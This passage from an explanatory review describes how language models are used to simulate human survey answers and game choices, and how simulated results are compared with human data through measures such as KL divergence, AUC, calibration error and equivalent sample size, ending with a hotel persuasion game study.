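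In a test of the method, GPT-4o chose between two brands of nappies, or neither, at 16 prices, with 1,000 runs at each price. The average variance was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for probabilities. Estimating the model's price sensitivity to within 10% of its true value took 93 runs per price with choices and 5 with probabilities. With one run per price, the average estimate was −8.754 from choices and −0.468 from probabilities, compared with a true value of −0.463.

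No people took part, so the "true" value here is GPT-4o's own behaviour across all the runs. Recording probabilities, like simulating more customers, removes noise but not bias.

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods of recording a model's answers against human data, using 32 million generated answers to four political surveys. Reading the probability of the first token was among the worst methods. Forcing the model to pick from the listed options best matched individuals' answers, while asking it to write out a percentage for each option best matched the spread of answers within groups. Letting the model write freely and then classifying the text also beat first-token probabilities in most comparisons, but it took far more computation than forcing a choice and was generally no more accurate. They recommend against methods based on token probabilities.

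This is consistent with Sun and Zhang's proof that probabilities and repeated choices agree when the prompt and format are the same. Ahnert and colleagues changed the format along with the method, and a model can favour a different option when it fills in a form than when it begins a sentence. It makes sense to first find a format that produces answers close to human data and then, where the software allows it, read the probabilities within that format. Ahnert and colleagues did not test this combination. It is also hard to use with models that reason before answering, because providers often hide the reasoning and the model may switch between options several times before its final answer.

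A choice predictor can learn from either kind of record. A common training objective penalises a prediction q by

−[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)],

where y is normally 1 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse". Setting y to 0.7 instead leads to the same best prediction, q = 0.7, with fewer simulated customers. In a game with several rounds, the program still has to draw an actual choice, since the feedback depends on it, so it makes sense to save both.

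### Turning written answers into ratings

Surveys often ask for a rating instead of a choice, and language models are bad at giving one. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. The paper comes from PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive. People mostly answered 4 or 5. When GPT-4o played the same consumers and gave a number directly, it nearly always answered 3.

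Maier and colleagues describe the 3s as a safe choice in the middle of the scale. A consumer may like a product but doubt its price, and a single rating has to reflect both opinions. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 to make the answers more random made little difference, so the model's probabilities must have been concentrated on 3 to begin with. Prompts that pushed the model towards higher ratings made the distribution somewhat more realistic, but the model became worse at distinguishing popular products from unpopular ones.

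Their alternative, semantic similarity rating, has the model answer in a sentence or two. A second model, called an embedding model, converts the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for five reference statements, one for each rating. The program measures how similar the answer is to each statement, subtracts the lowest similarity from all five, and divides by the total:

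p(r) = (sᵣ − s_min) / (sum of all such differences).

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.62, 0.66, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.75. Subtracting the lowest, 0.62, from each leaves 0, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.13. Dividing these by their sum, 0.42, gives probabilities of 0%, 10%, 21%, 38% and 31%, and the average rating is 3.9. Maier and colleagues repeated this with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

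They compared the distributions using a score that is 1 when the simulated and human distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.26 with direct ratings, 0.72 when it wrote an answer and then rated it, and 0.88 with semantic similarity. The simulated and human average ratings of the 57 products had a correlation of 0.72, and they report that the method achieved 90% of human test-retest reliability. However, nobody took the survey twice. They estimated this reliability by splitting each survey's respondents at random and correlating the two halves.

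The distribution is realistic partly because the formula spreads every answer over several ratings. When Maier and colleagues left out the consumers' demographic details in one experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash's distributions became more realistic, with the score rising from 0.80 to 0.91, but its correlation with the human product averages fell from 91% of the ceiling to 16%, or 50% with the best set of reference statements. A company that judged the simulation by its distribution could therefore conclude that it worked, yet learn almost nothing about which product to launch.

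The reference statements are a further weakness, because Maier and colleagues tuned them by hand on the same 57 surveys. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) tried the conversion on 69 written answers from eight subject areas. It gave exactly the expected rating for about two-thirds of the answers, ranging from a third in the worst area to 90% in the best. In a smaller pilot, replacing formal survey language in the reference statements with everyday language raised accuracy by 29 percentage points. Claude, rating the text directly, was right 87% of the time. So a chat model may rate individual answers more accurately than the conversion does, even though its ratings produced a less realistic distribution in Maier and colleagues' data.

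All of this concerns stated intentions. The products in the 57 surveys were hypothetical, so there were no sales to predict, and people who say they will "definitely" buy something often don't. For the phone company, a simulated rating of how likely a customer is to renew is a poor substitute for a simulated renewal decision, and both may differ from what the customer actually does.

### Telling the model to act human

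Models don't get tired or careless, so researchers sometimes tell them to answer as if they did. Pilli and Nallur compared three instructions. In the minimal one, they told the model only that it was a participant in a research study. In another, they called it a human participant and asked it to answer "as naturally as you would in everyday life". In the strongest, they told it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and to lean towards intuitive, sometimes irrational judgements.

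One of Pilli and Nallur's problems tested status quo bias, the tendency to keep what one already has. Participants inherited an investment in either a moderate-risk or a high-risk company and could keep it or switch. They report no bias in people, with h = 0.08 after the easy conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 0.15 with the minimal instruction and 0.01 with the natural one, but 2.77 when told to be biased. Pilli and Nallur conclude that the explicit instruction produced a bias people didn't have.

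The human choices that Pilli and Nallur print do not support their claim about people. Of the people who inherited the moderate-risk investment, 74% kept it, and 78% of those who inherited the high-risk one kept theirs. When neither was the status quo, only 27% chose high risk. Unless the table mislabels the options, this is a strong status quo bias. Their figure of 0.08 matches a comparison of the 74% with the 78%, but even people who always kept their inheritance would score zero on that measure. Comparing the share of each group that chose the moderate-risk investment gives h = 1.09. If Pilli and Nallur calculated the model's score the same way as the human one, GPT-4.1's 2.77 would mean that it nearly always picked the same investment whichever one it had inherited, which is the opposite of status quo bias.

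Their companion study reuses the investment data, so it can't settle the matter, but it also includes a restaurant problem that doesn't depend on this calculation. The problem gave the same distance in either miles or minutes. After the demanding conversation, the wording had no significant effect on people (h = 0.14) or on GPT-4.1 with the minimal (h = 0.24) or natural (h = 0.12) instruction. With the instruction to be biased, h was 0.93 for GPT-4.1, so here the instruction does seem to have created an effect that people lacked.

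In other cases, telling the model to be biased helped. For the public transport message after the easy conversation, GPT-4.1's h was 2.22 with the minimal instruction and 0.35 with the instruction to be biased, much closer to the human 0.23. Pilli and Nallur also counted how often each model agreed with people on whether there was a significant bias, across six problems and two kinds of conversation. The instruction to be biased lowered GPT-4.1's agreement from 75% to 58% but raised GPT-5's from 33% to 67%. Half of these comparisons involve status quo problems, so the percentages may change if the researchers recalculate the human effects.

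Recording only the model's choices at temperature 0 probably exaggerated its biases as well. At that setting, the model picks the most probable option, so an instruction that raises the probability of keeping an investment from 0.49 to 0.51 can turn a group of simulated participants from nearly all switching to nearly all keeping. Recording the probabilities would let a researcher distinguish such a small shift from a real change in behaviour.

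## How simulated choices are compared with human ones

Once the phone company has real answers from some of its customers, it can compare them with the simulated answers in several ways. It can check whether a bigger discount raises acceptance in both sets of data, and whether it does so by the same amount. It can also compare the full spread of answers, each customer's answers with those of her own simulation, or the way choices change from one renewal to the next. Or it can test only whether a predictor trained on the simulated choices forecasts the real ones, regardless of how closely the two sets resemble each other. Success on one of these tests doesn't guarantee success on another, so a claim that a simulation "matched people" means little without the test used and the score.

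### The direction and size of an effect

An effect is the difference a change makes, such as the extra acceptances from a larger discount. The least demanding test is whether the simulated effect has the right direction. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which tested 133 published findings on media effects, notes that almost all earlier tests checked only direction. A coin toss would get about half of the directions right, and the materials of a published experiment often make the expected result easy to guess.

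A stricter test also compares statistical significance. Researchers call an effect significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as large (usually less than 5% of the time). *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* counts a non-significant human finding as reproduced only if the simulated result is also non-significant. For this test, the number of simulated participants should match the number of human participants, because almost any difference becomes significant in a large enough sample.

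Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects*, repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Each model reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The models also succeeded less often in studies of race, gender and ethics.

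Where the human study had found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. This result greatly reduces the value of the first. Suppose the phone company tries out 200 advertising messages on simulated customers, and 100 of the messages would work on real ones. At rates in the middle of these ranges, about 77 of the messages that work would have a significant simulated effect, and so would about 75 of those that don't. A significant result in the simulation would be almost no evidence that a message works. (The true picture may be a little better, since human studies sometimes miss real effects.)

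The false alarms may arise partly because simulated answers vary too little. Cui and colleagues raise the possibility that their simulated data were less noisy, and point to the narrower confidence intervals. Suppose two messages differ by 0.2 points in average rating among both real and simulated customers, with 100 customers of each kind seeing each message. The usual test divides this difference by its standard error, s × √(2/100), where s is the standard deviation of the ratings, and counts the difference as significant if the result is at least about 2. If s is 1.5 among real customers, the result is 0.2/0.21 ≈ 0.9, which is not significant. If s is 0.5 among simulated customers, the result is 0.2/0.07 ≈ 2.8, which is significant.

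Too little variety in simulated answers can also inflate an effect's reported size. Psychologists often divide the raw difference by the spread of answers. In this example, that gives 0.2/1.5 ≈ 0.13 for real customers and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for simulated ones, three times as large. Cui and colleagues found simulated effects about two to three times the human ones on a measure that also depends on the spread (Fisher's z, a transformed correlation). Too little variety alone could explain a difference that large, but models can also exaggerate the raw difference, as in the phone company's discount example.

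*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, focused on the size of experimental effects. It drew on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to publish only the results that worked. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would respond to each version of the materials, and the difference between versions was the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, as good as or better than people's forecasts.

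The project's later paper, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between predicted and actual effects stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization is unlikely to explain it.

But the predicted effects were too large, which a correlation can't detect. If three messages raise acceptance by 1, 2 and 3 points in reality and by 2, 4 and 6 in the simulation, the correlation is still 1. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, estimates that the predicted effects are about double the real ones. This matters little to a company that only wants to pick the best message, but it could lead a researcher planning an experiment to recruit too few participants. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so planning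 for an effect twice the true size means recruiting a quarter of the people required.

The correlation also depends on which effects the researchers compare. In a second archive, of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, it was lower, though still comparable to that of experts' pooled forecasts. A megastudy tests how many treatments affect the same outcome. Those effects may be closer in size than effects from unrelated experiments, and therefore harder to rank. Hullman and colleagues give correlations of roughly 0.85 and 0.5 for the two big projects. The 0.85 is the figure for Hewitt and colleagues, so the 0.5 must be for Cui and colleagues.

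A smaller test suggests that models don't all exaggerate effects by the same factor. *LLMs in the Lab* describes simulated datasets that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity produced using only the registered plans of randomised trials, including one on mathematical reasoning and one on social judgement. All three got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size, while Perplexity came closest to the human data. Before dividing simulated effects by a correction factor, researchers would therefore have to estimate that factor from human answers for each model, and perhaps for each kind of study.

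### Two samples with the same average

Suppose the phone company asks 100 real and 100 simulated customers to rate how fair a new price is, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair).

| Rating | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 |

The real and simulated customers both give an average rating of exactly 3, but the real customers are sharply divided, while nearly all the simulated ones are neutral. A company that compared only the averages would overlook the 30 real customers most likely to leave.

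Several measures compare whole distributions. Write p(r) for the share of real customers who give rating r, and q(r) for the share of simulated ones. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = sum over r of p(r) × log[p(r)/q(r)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the distribution of human answers, p, with the distribution of simulated answers, q. It is the average extra penalty for predicting human answers with q instead of p, using the same logarithmic penalty that researchers use to train choice predictors. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

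For the fairness ratings, the KL divergence is infinite, because no simulated customer gave a 1 or a 5 and the formula therefore divides by zero. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) = 1.6 bits, so researchers should state which order they used. Even a good simulation can produce an infinite value, because an answer with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing among 100 simulated customers. Researchers can avoid infinite values by adding a small amount to every count, but the result then depends on the amount.

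The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is always finite, doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions, and runs from 0 to 1 bit. Here the average distribution is 15%, 10%, 50%, 10% and 15%. The two KL terms are 0.34 and 0.54, and their mean, the JS divergence, is 0.44. Some software returns the square root instead, which would be 0.66.

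Both divergences treat the ratings as unordered labels. If every real customer answered 5, a simulation in which everybody answered 4 would have the same JS divergence as one in which everybody answered 1. The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, takes the order into account. It is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the simulated answers to turn them into the human ones. On a five-point scale,

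W = sum over r from 1 to 4 of |P(r) − Q(r)|,

where P(r) and Q(r) are the shares of answers at or below r. For the fairness ratings, one would move 30 simulated customers from 3 to 1 and another 30 from 3 to 5, two steps each, so the distance is (60 + 60)/100 = 1.2 rating points. For choices without a natural order, such as brands of phone, the JS divergence makes more sense.

Hullman and colleagues found that some studies compare simulated and human answers using the KL divergence and others using the Wasserstein distance. They also describe tests in which human judges try to distinguish simulated answers from real ones. Such tests are poor at detecting uniformity if the judges see one answer at a time, because a single simulated rating of 3 looks human and is suspicious only when all 80 simulated ratings are 3.

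### Scores for individual predictions

A simulation can match the distribution of human answers exactly and still be wrong about most individuals. If the company randomly reassigned the 100 real fairness ratings among the customers, the distribution would not change, but on average only 24 customers would get a rating that matched their own. To measure how well a simulation predicts individuals, researchers usually start with accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct.

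Simulated choices can be more accurate individually but less realistic in their overall distribution. Suppose 70% of customers accept an offer and the company knows nothing else about them. Predicting "accept" for all of them is right 70% of the time but produces no refusals. Simulated customers who accept at random with probability 0.7 have the right distribution but match real customers only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A researcher who chooses prompts by their accuracy may therefore end up with simulated participants who are too alike, which is a problem if the researcher then trains a predictor on their differences.

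High accuracy can also be trivial. If 90% of customers renew anyway, a predictor that outputs "renew" for everyone is 90% accurate and useless for deciding whom to call. The AUC, short for area under the ROC curve, measures whether a predictor separates the people who renew from those who leave. Take every possible pair of one customer who renewed and one who left, and count how often the first had the higher predicted probability of renewing:

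AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

If the two customers who renewed had predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, and the two who left had 0.7 and 0.3, the customer who renewed has the higher prediction in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1, and identical predictions for everyone give 0.5, however many customers renew.

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. A company that uses the probabilities to set a budget also needs calibration, and the common measure of that is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into groups of similar probability, often ten, and compare the average prediction in each group with how often the event happened:

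ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |average prediction − observed frequency|.

If a predictor gives 100 customers a 90% chance of accepting and 75 accept, the gap is |0.90 − 0.75| = 0.15. If these are its only predictions, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. If it gives another 100 customers a 60% chance and 55 accept, that group's gap is 0.05. Each group contains half the customers, so the ECE is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.10.

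The phone company's discount predictor shows how far these scores can diverge. It gave acceptance probabilities of 95% and 10% for the two discounts, when the true rates were 70% and 30%. If equal numbers of customers receive each offer, its accuracy is 70% and its AUC is 0.70, the same as for a predictor that outputs the true rates. But its ECE is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.225, while the other predictor's is zero.

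A low ECE doesn't prove that a predictor is skilled either. Half of these customers accept, so a predictor that gave each of them a 50% chance would have an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5. ECE is also unreliable in small samples. In a group of ten predictions of 50%, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an average gap of about 0.12 by chance. Comparing two ECEs therefore requires knowing how many human choices each is based on and how the researchers grouped the predictions.

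### Choices over several rounds

When people choose repeatedly, simulated choices can match human ones on average in every round but still differ greatly in their pattern across rounds. Suppose half of the phone company's customers accept its offer each year for three years. If the same half accepts every time, 50% of customers accept all three offers, but if simulated customers decide independently each year with a probability of one half, only 12.5% do. The yearly acceptance rates are identical, but a long-term revenue forecast based on the simulation would be badly wrong.

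Researchers can compare simulated choices with human ones in two ways. They can show the model a real person's history, have it predict the next choice, and then replace its prediction with what the person did before it predicts the following one. This keeps errors from building up, so it suits a predictor that will always have customers' records. Or they can let the model continue from its own earlier choices and compare the complete sequences with human ones. Hullman and colleagues cite the argument that this second procedure is a better test of whether a model can generate behaviour. It is also closer to how researchers produce training data for multi-round games, where there is no human record to correct the model.

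### How much human data a model can replace

None of these scores directly answers a question that matters to anyone with a research budget, which is how many people they would otherwise have to recruit. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior*, propose a measure in that unit. A language model's equivalent sample size is the smallest number of human observations with which a conventional predictor does at least as well:

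N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(LLM).

e(LLM) is the language model's average error, and e(N) is the expected error of a predictor trained on data from N people. e(N) normally falls as N grows, and N* is the number of people at which it equals e(LLM).

The researchers tried the measure on the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. Each prompt described a respondent, such as a married 37-year-old man in Tennessee with one child, 14 years of education and a job in architecture and engineering. GPT-4 answered questions as that person about home ownership, smoking, drinking or hourly pay. Its training data ended in April 2023 and the survey released this wave in October 2024, so GPT-4 could not have memorised these records.

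Gao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with two standard kinds of predictor trained on the survey: a regression with a penalty that keeps it simple, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They divided the respondents into blocks of N people, trained a predictor on each block, and tested it on everyone else. They increased N until they could no longer conclude, at 95% confidence, that GPT-4 was better. This gives a lower bound on the equivalent sample size.

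| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size, against regression | Equivalent sample size, against random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% wrong | at least 676 | at least 590 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | at least 59 | at least 41 |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean squared error) | at least 20 | at least 17 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

GPT-4 was wrong about equally often on home ownership and smoking, but its answers were as useful as data from hundreds of people for predicting home ownership and possibly of no use for predicting smoking. The likely reason is that most Americans don't smoke. With a single observation, a predictor can only assume that everybody is like that person. If 13% of people smoke, this rule is wrong 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 23% of the time, the same as GPT-4, and always guessing "non-smoker" would be wrong only 13% of the time.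 Home ownership is much more evenly split and depends on age, marriage, income and location together, so a predictor needs many examples to learn the pattern that GPT-4 already has.

Every equivalent sample size is at least 1 by definition, so the smoking result means only that no value was detected in GPT-4's answers, which may still have some. Gao and colleagues stress that an equivalent sample size depends on the prompt, the language model and the rival predictor. They recommend strong rivals because one that learns slowly would make the language model look more valuable.

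A language model with an equivalent sample size of 600 observations would greatly help the phone company in a country where it has no customers yet, but would add little in its home country, where it has records of thousands of past renewals.

Gao and colleagues applied their measure to direct predictions, but it could also describe simulated training data as the number of human players whose choices would train an equally good predictor. That number would depend on how the predictor is scored. In the hotel game, training on enough simulated players produced a more accurate predictor than training on 110 people, but probably a less well calibrated one.

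### Agreement with itself

Steffen Jahn and three co-authors tested whether a company without human data can trust a simulation because it gives similar results when run again. Their study, summarised in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), repeated a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They recruited a new human sample for each wave through Prolific, an online platform, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study includes 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables.

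One study compared three ways of creating simulated respondents by measuring how often results passed a consistency check between waves. In the simplest, one prompt produced a whole batch, and the average pass rate was 0.59. The rate was 0.75 when the model built respondents one after another. It was 0.86 when the model first wrote a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, compared with 0.87 for the human samples.

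Agreement with the human answers improved much less, and on average stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but the 0.87 serves much the same purpose as the test-retest ceiling does for individuals. Human samples from different weeks agreed well, so noise in the human data is unlikely to explain most of the mismatch. Jahn and colleagues made the simulation more repeatable but did not remove most of its bias.

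Demographics and broad preferences were relatively stable from wave to wave. Product perceptions and the relationships between variables were much less stable, and a choice predictor has to learn those relationships.

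## Predicting human players from simulated ones in a hotel persuasion game

In the hotel game, Shapira and colleagues tested whether a predictor can learn what people will do from simulated players alone. They trained the same small predictors on simulated players and on human players, then scored how well they predicted other people's choices. The full study came out in July 2026, but the language models that generated its data date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

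### Six travel agents, one review per round

In each of ten rounds, a travel agent tries to get a traveller to book a hotel. The agent has seven real Booking.com reviews of the hotel, each with a text and a score from 1 to 10. The hotel counts as good if its average score is at least 8, which is true of about half of the 1,068 hotels in the game. The agent sends the traveller the text of one review, without the score. The traveller books or stays at home, and then learns whether the hotel was good.

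Let q be 1 for a good hotel and 0 for a bad one, and let a be 1 if the traveller books and 0 otherwise. The payoffs are

agent: u(a) = a

traveller: v(a, q) = 1 if a = q, otherwise 0.

The agent earns a point for every booking. The traveller earns a point for booking a good hotel or avoiding a bad one, so their interests conflict only when the hotel is bad.

The agents are simple programs, each with a fixed rule for choosing the review. Suppose a hotel's scores are 9.6, 9.2, 8.3, 7.5, 7.1, 6.7 and 5.0. The average is 7.6, so the hotel is bad.

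| Agent | Rule | Score of the review it sends here |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Always the highest score | 9.6 |
| Average | Always the score closest to the average | 7.5 |
| Honest | Highest for a good hotel, lowest for a bad one | 5.0 |
| Ambiguous | Highest for a good hotel, closest to the average for a bad one | 7.5 |
| Choice-based adaptive | Closest to the average if the traveller booked last time, otherwise highest | 7.5 or 9.6 |
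| Points-based adaptive | Closest to the average for a good hotel; for a bad one, highest if the traveller has more points than the agent, otherwise lowest | 9.6 or 5.0 |

A rave review from the Honest agent guarantees a good hotel, but the same review from the Greedy agent is only weak evidence of one, because many bad hotels have at least one delighted guest. Travellers don't know which rule an agent follows and have to infer it from earlier rounds, so how they should react to a review depends on those rounds.

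### The human and simulated players

Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) had already collected the human data with a mobile app for *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*. To get past an agent, a player had to reach a target score in one game, set between 8 and 10 points depending on the agent. The 210 people who got past all six agents made 71,579 decisions and played a median of 34.5 games each. Some played for a place in a $100 lottery and others for half a point on a course grade. At least half of the participants were students, and the data exclude people who gave up before the end.

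People responded faster in later games, which suggested that they were paying less attention. For the 2026 study, the researchers therefore kept only each person's first two games against each agent. This left at most 120 decisions per person and about 25,000 in total.

The chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B, Google's Chat-Bison and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Meta's Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B generated the data. (72B, 70B and 8B are model sizes in billions of adjustable numbers.) They faced the same agents and hotels as the human players, also for up to two games per agent. Each simulated player's prompt opened with a line assigning it one of eight personas. Two were an optimistic person and a pessimistic person. The other six were people who each cared about one aspect of a hotel: its price, facilities, room, location, staff or sanitary conditions.

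These personas contain very little detail, but they helped. With Chat-Bison, a mixture of all eight reached a given accuracy with fewer simulated players than a prompt with no persona, and the difference grew as the target accuracy rose. Shapira and colleagues ran this comparison only on Chat-Bison, then used personas with every generator.

They print the start of one session, in which the simulated player cares about price. An agent called David sends a review in which a guest praises only the location and complains of a faulty keycard, a bathroom with no light and, the next morning, no water. The simulated player books anyway, which few people would probably do. The program replies that the hotel was bad and that the player earns no points. David's next review praises a spacious and very clean apartment, and the player books again.

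The prompt contains much of what human players read, including a warning that agents "don't always want the best for you". Human players also read in the app-store description that the agent gets a reward for every booking, and that a lottery based on the hotel's average rating decides how the holiday turns out. Neither detail is in the printed prompt, so people and models may have interpreted the game slightly differently.

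Simulated players from Google's models cost about $0.50 each. Generating the 4,177 players from Qwen took almost 22 days on eight data-centre graphics processors. The researchers stopped at about 1,000 to 1,600 players for two of the generators because of the expense.

### Accuracy on real people

The predictors received a list of features rather than the text of the reviews. These features included whether the positive part mentions the staff, how long the negative part is, whether the player booked last time and whether that hotel was good. Shapira and colleagues tried four types of predictor. An LSTM processes the rounds in order and keeps a running summary. Mamba is a newer network that also processes sequences. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can compare any earlier rounds directly. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and treats each round separately. The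 LSTM did best, so most of the later results use it.

The researchers tested each predictor on 50 random groups of 100 people and averaged the accuracies.

They also built a sentiment baseline, a simulated player whose choices depend only on how positive the review sounds. Qwen rated each review, and the player booked if a score drawn from Qwen's probabilities reached the threshold for a good hotel. The player therefore behaves the same way however often an agent has deceived it.

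| Source of the training data | 64 players | 256 players | 1,024 players | 4,096 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-72B | 77.12% | 77.72% | 78.63% | 79.08% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.13% | 76.67% | 77.34% | – |
| Chat-Bison | 73.65% | 74.72% | 75.75% | 76.04% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.84% | 75.53% | 75.74% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.04% | 71.72% | 71.54% | 71.93% |
| Sentiment baseline | 76.40% | 76.38% | 76.67% | 76.59% |

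A predictor trained on 110 people scored about 77.6%. Predictors trained on players simulated by Qwen scored higher once there were a few hundred simulated players, and with 4,096 the difference was about 1.5 percentage points.

That comparison used 37 simulated players for each person. With 128 simulated players, close to the number of people, Qwen's data gave 77.35%, slightly less than the human data. So there is no evidence that one simulated player provides more useful training data than one person. The result does support the claim that a few thousand simulated players from a good generator can be more useful than a hundred people, when no more people are available. Nobody has compared 4,096 simulated players with 4,096 people, and the predictors trained on human data were still improving as the number of people rose from 32 to 110.

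A lead of one and a half points means three more correct forecasts in every 200. People booked about 1.4 times as often as they stayed at home, so always predicting "book" would be right about 58% of the time. The sentiment baseline raises this to almost 77%. Everything else in the Qwen players' behaviour, including how they reacted to being misled, added about two and a half points. All 50 test groups came from the same 210 app users. Averaging over the groups evens out the luck of each draw, but the methods could still rank differently in another population.

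The choice of generator mattered more than the choice between simulated and human data. At 1,024 players, accuracy ranged from 71.54% to 78.63% across the five generators and averaged 75.8%, below the sentiment baseline. Only the data from Qwen and Gemini beat that baseline, and only Qwen's beat the data from the 110 people. Llama-3-70B is almost the same size as Qwen-2-72B, but its data gave an accuracy nearly three points lower. More data didn't help the Llama models. A company that picked one of the five without any human data would probably have done better with the sentiment baseline. It would still have needed a lab, or at least a small human sample, to find out which model could replace the lab.

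Results also varied by agent. Against every agent, the Qwen-trained predictor beat one trained on data from 32 people, and against several it beat one trained on data from 110. One of its clearest successes was against the Greedy agent, which won the most bookings from both people and simulated players. Against the Honest agent, the sentiment baseline beat both the Qwen-trained and the human-trained predictors. This makes sense because a traveller who has come to trust the Honest agent only needs to judge whether the review is positive.

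Even if a company is interested in only one kind of seller, training on games with other sellers as well can help. Shapira and colleagues tested this with the Qwen players, and for each of the six agents, training on the games with all six was better than training only on the games with that agent.

### Why accuracy can survive when calibration doesn't

For all five generators, predictors trained on 1,024 simulated players had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than a predictor trained on 110 people. ECE is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. However, generators that produced more accurate predictors also tended to produce better-calibrated ones.

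To see how a predictor can gain accuracy and lose calibration, let p be the share of people who book in some situation and s the share of simulated players who do. With enough simulated data, the predictor outputs s. If p and s are both above 50%, or both below, its forecast is the best one possible, however far apart they are. If they are on opposite sides, the predictor forecasts the less popular choice and loses |2p − 1| in accuracy. The calibration gap is |p − s| in either case. With some invented figures:

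| Situation | People who book | Simulated players who book | Best possible accuracy | Predictor's accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rave review, reliable agent | 80% | 97% | 80% | 80% | 17 points |
| Mixed review | 55% | 45% | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Poor review | 25% | 4% | 75% | 75% | 21 points |
| Average | | | 70% | 67% | 16 points |

The predictor's probabilities are off by 16 percentage points on average (an ECE of 0.16), but its accuracy is only about three points below the maximum. It picks the less common choice only where people are nearly evenly split, so those mistakes lower its accuracy very little.

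A predictor trained on 110 people learns from the right population but from few examples, so its estimates are noisy and some fall on the wrong side of 50%. Training on thousands of simulated players removes most of that noise, but it also makes the predictor reproduce s more exactly, including where s differs from p. Shapira and colleagues give much the same explanation and cite earlier work in which well-calibrated models became miscalibrated on data from a new source.

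Checking calibration on more simulated data wouldn't reveal the problem. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model stood in for people judging whether a text was written by AI. A predictor trained on 21,263 of the model's decisions had an ECE of only 0.02 on the simulated data. But it was calibrated to the wrong population, because the simulated judges were right 76.4% of the time and real people 51.3%, barely better than guessing.

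Calibration matters more when a booking site forecasts its revenue than when it only predicts whether a given traveller will book. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) argues that calibration is as important as accuracy for any simulation of people, because human behaviour is too noisy to predict with certainty.

### Three ways to use 110 people

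Shapira and colleagues looked for the best way to use a small human sample. The simplest method was to train on the 110 people and the simulated players together, which improved accuracy and gave better calibration than training on the people alone.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the worst of the five generators, on the same people's games. They used the fine-tuned model to forecast people's choices directly and to generate new simulated players for training an LSTM.

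| Method | Human data used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on people | 110 people | about 77.6% |
| LSTM trained on Qwen's players | None | 79.1% |
| LSTM trained on Qwen's players and people | 110 people | 79.5% |
| Llama-3-8B forecasting directly | None | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B forecasting directly | 110 people | 79.6% |
| LSTM trained on the fine-tuned Llama's players | 110 people | 80.1% |
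| LSTM trained on the fine-tuned Llama's players and people | The same 110 people, twice | 80.1% |

Fine-tuning took Llama from the worst generator of training data to the best. Predictors trained on its simulated players were about 72% accurate before fine-tuning, and one reached 80.1% afterwards, beating the predictor trained on data from a model nine times Llama's size. The top four methods that use human data are within 0.6 points of each other, so their order may not hold elsewhere, but the eight-point improvement from Llama's data is much less likely to be due to chance.

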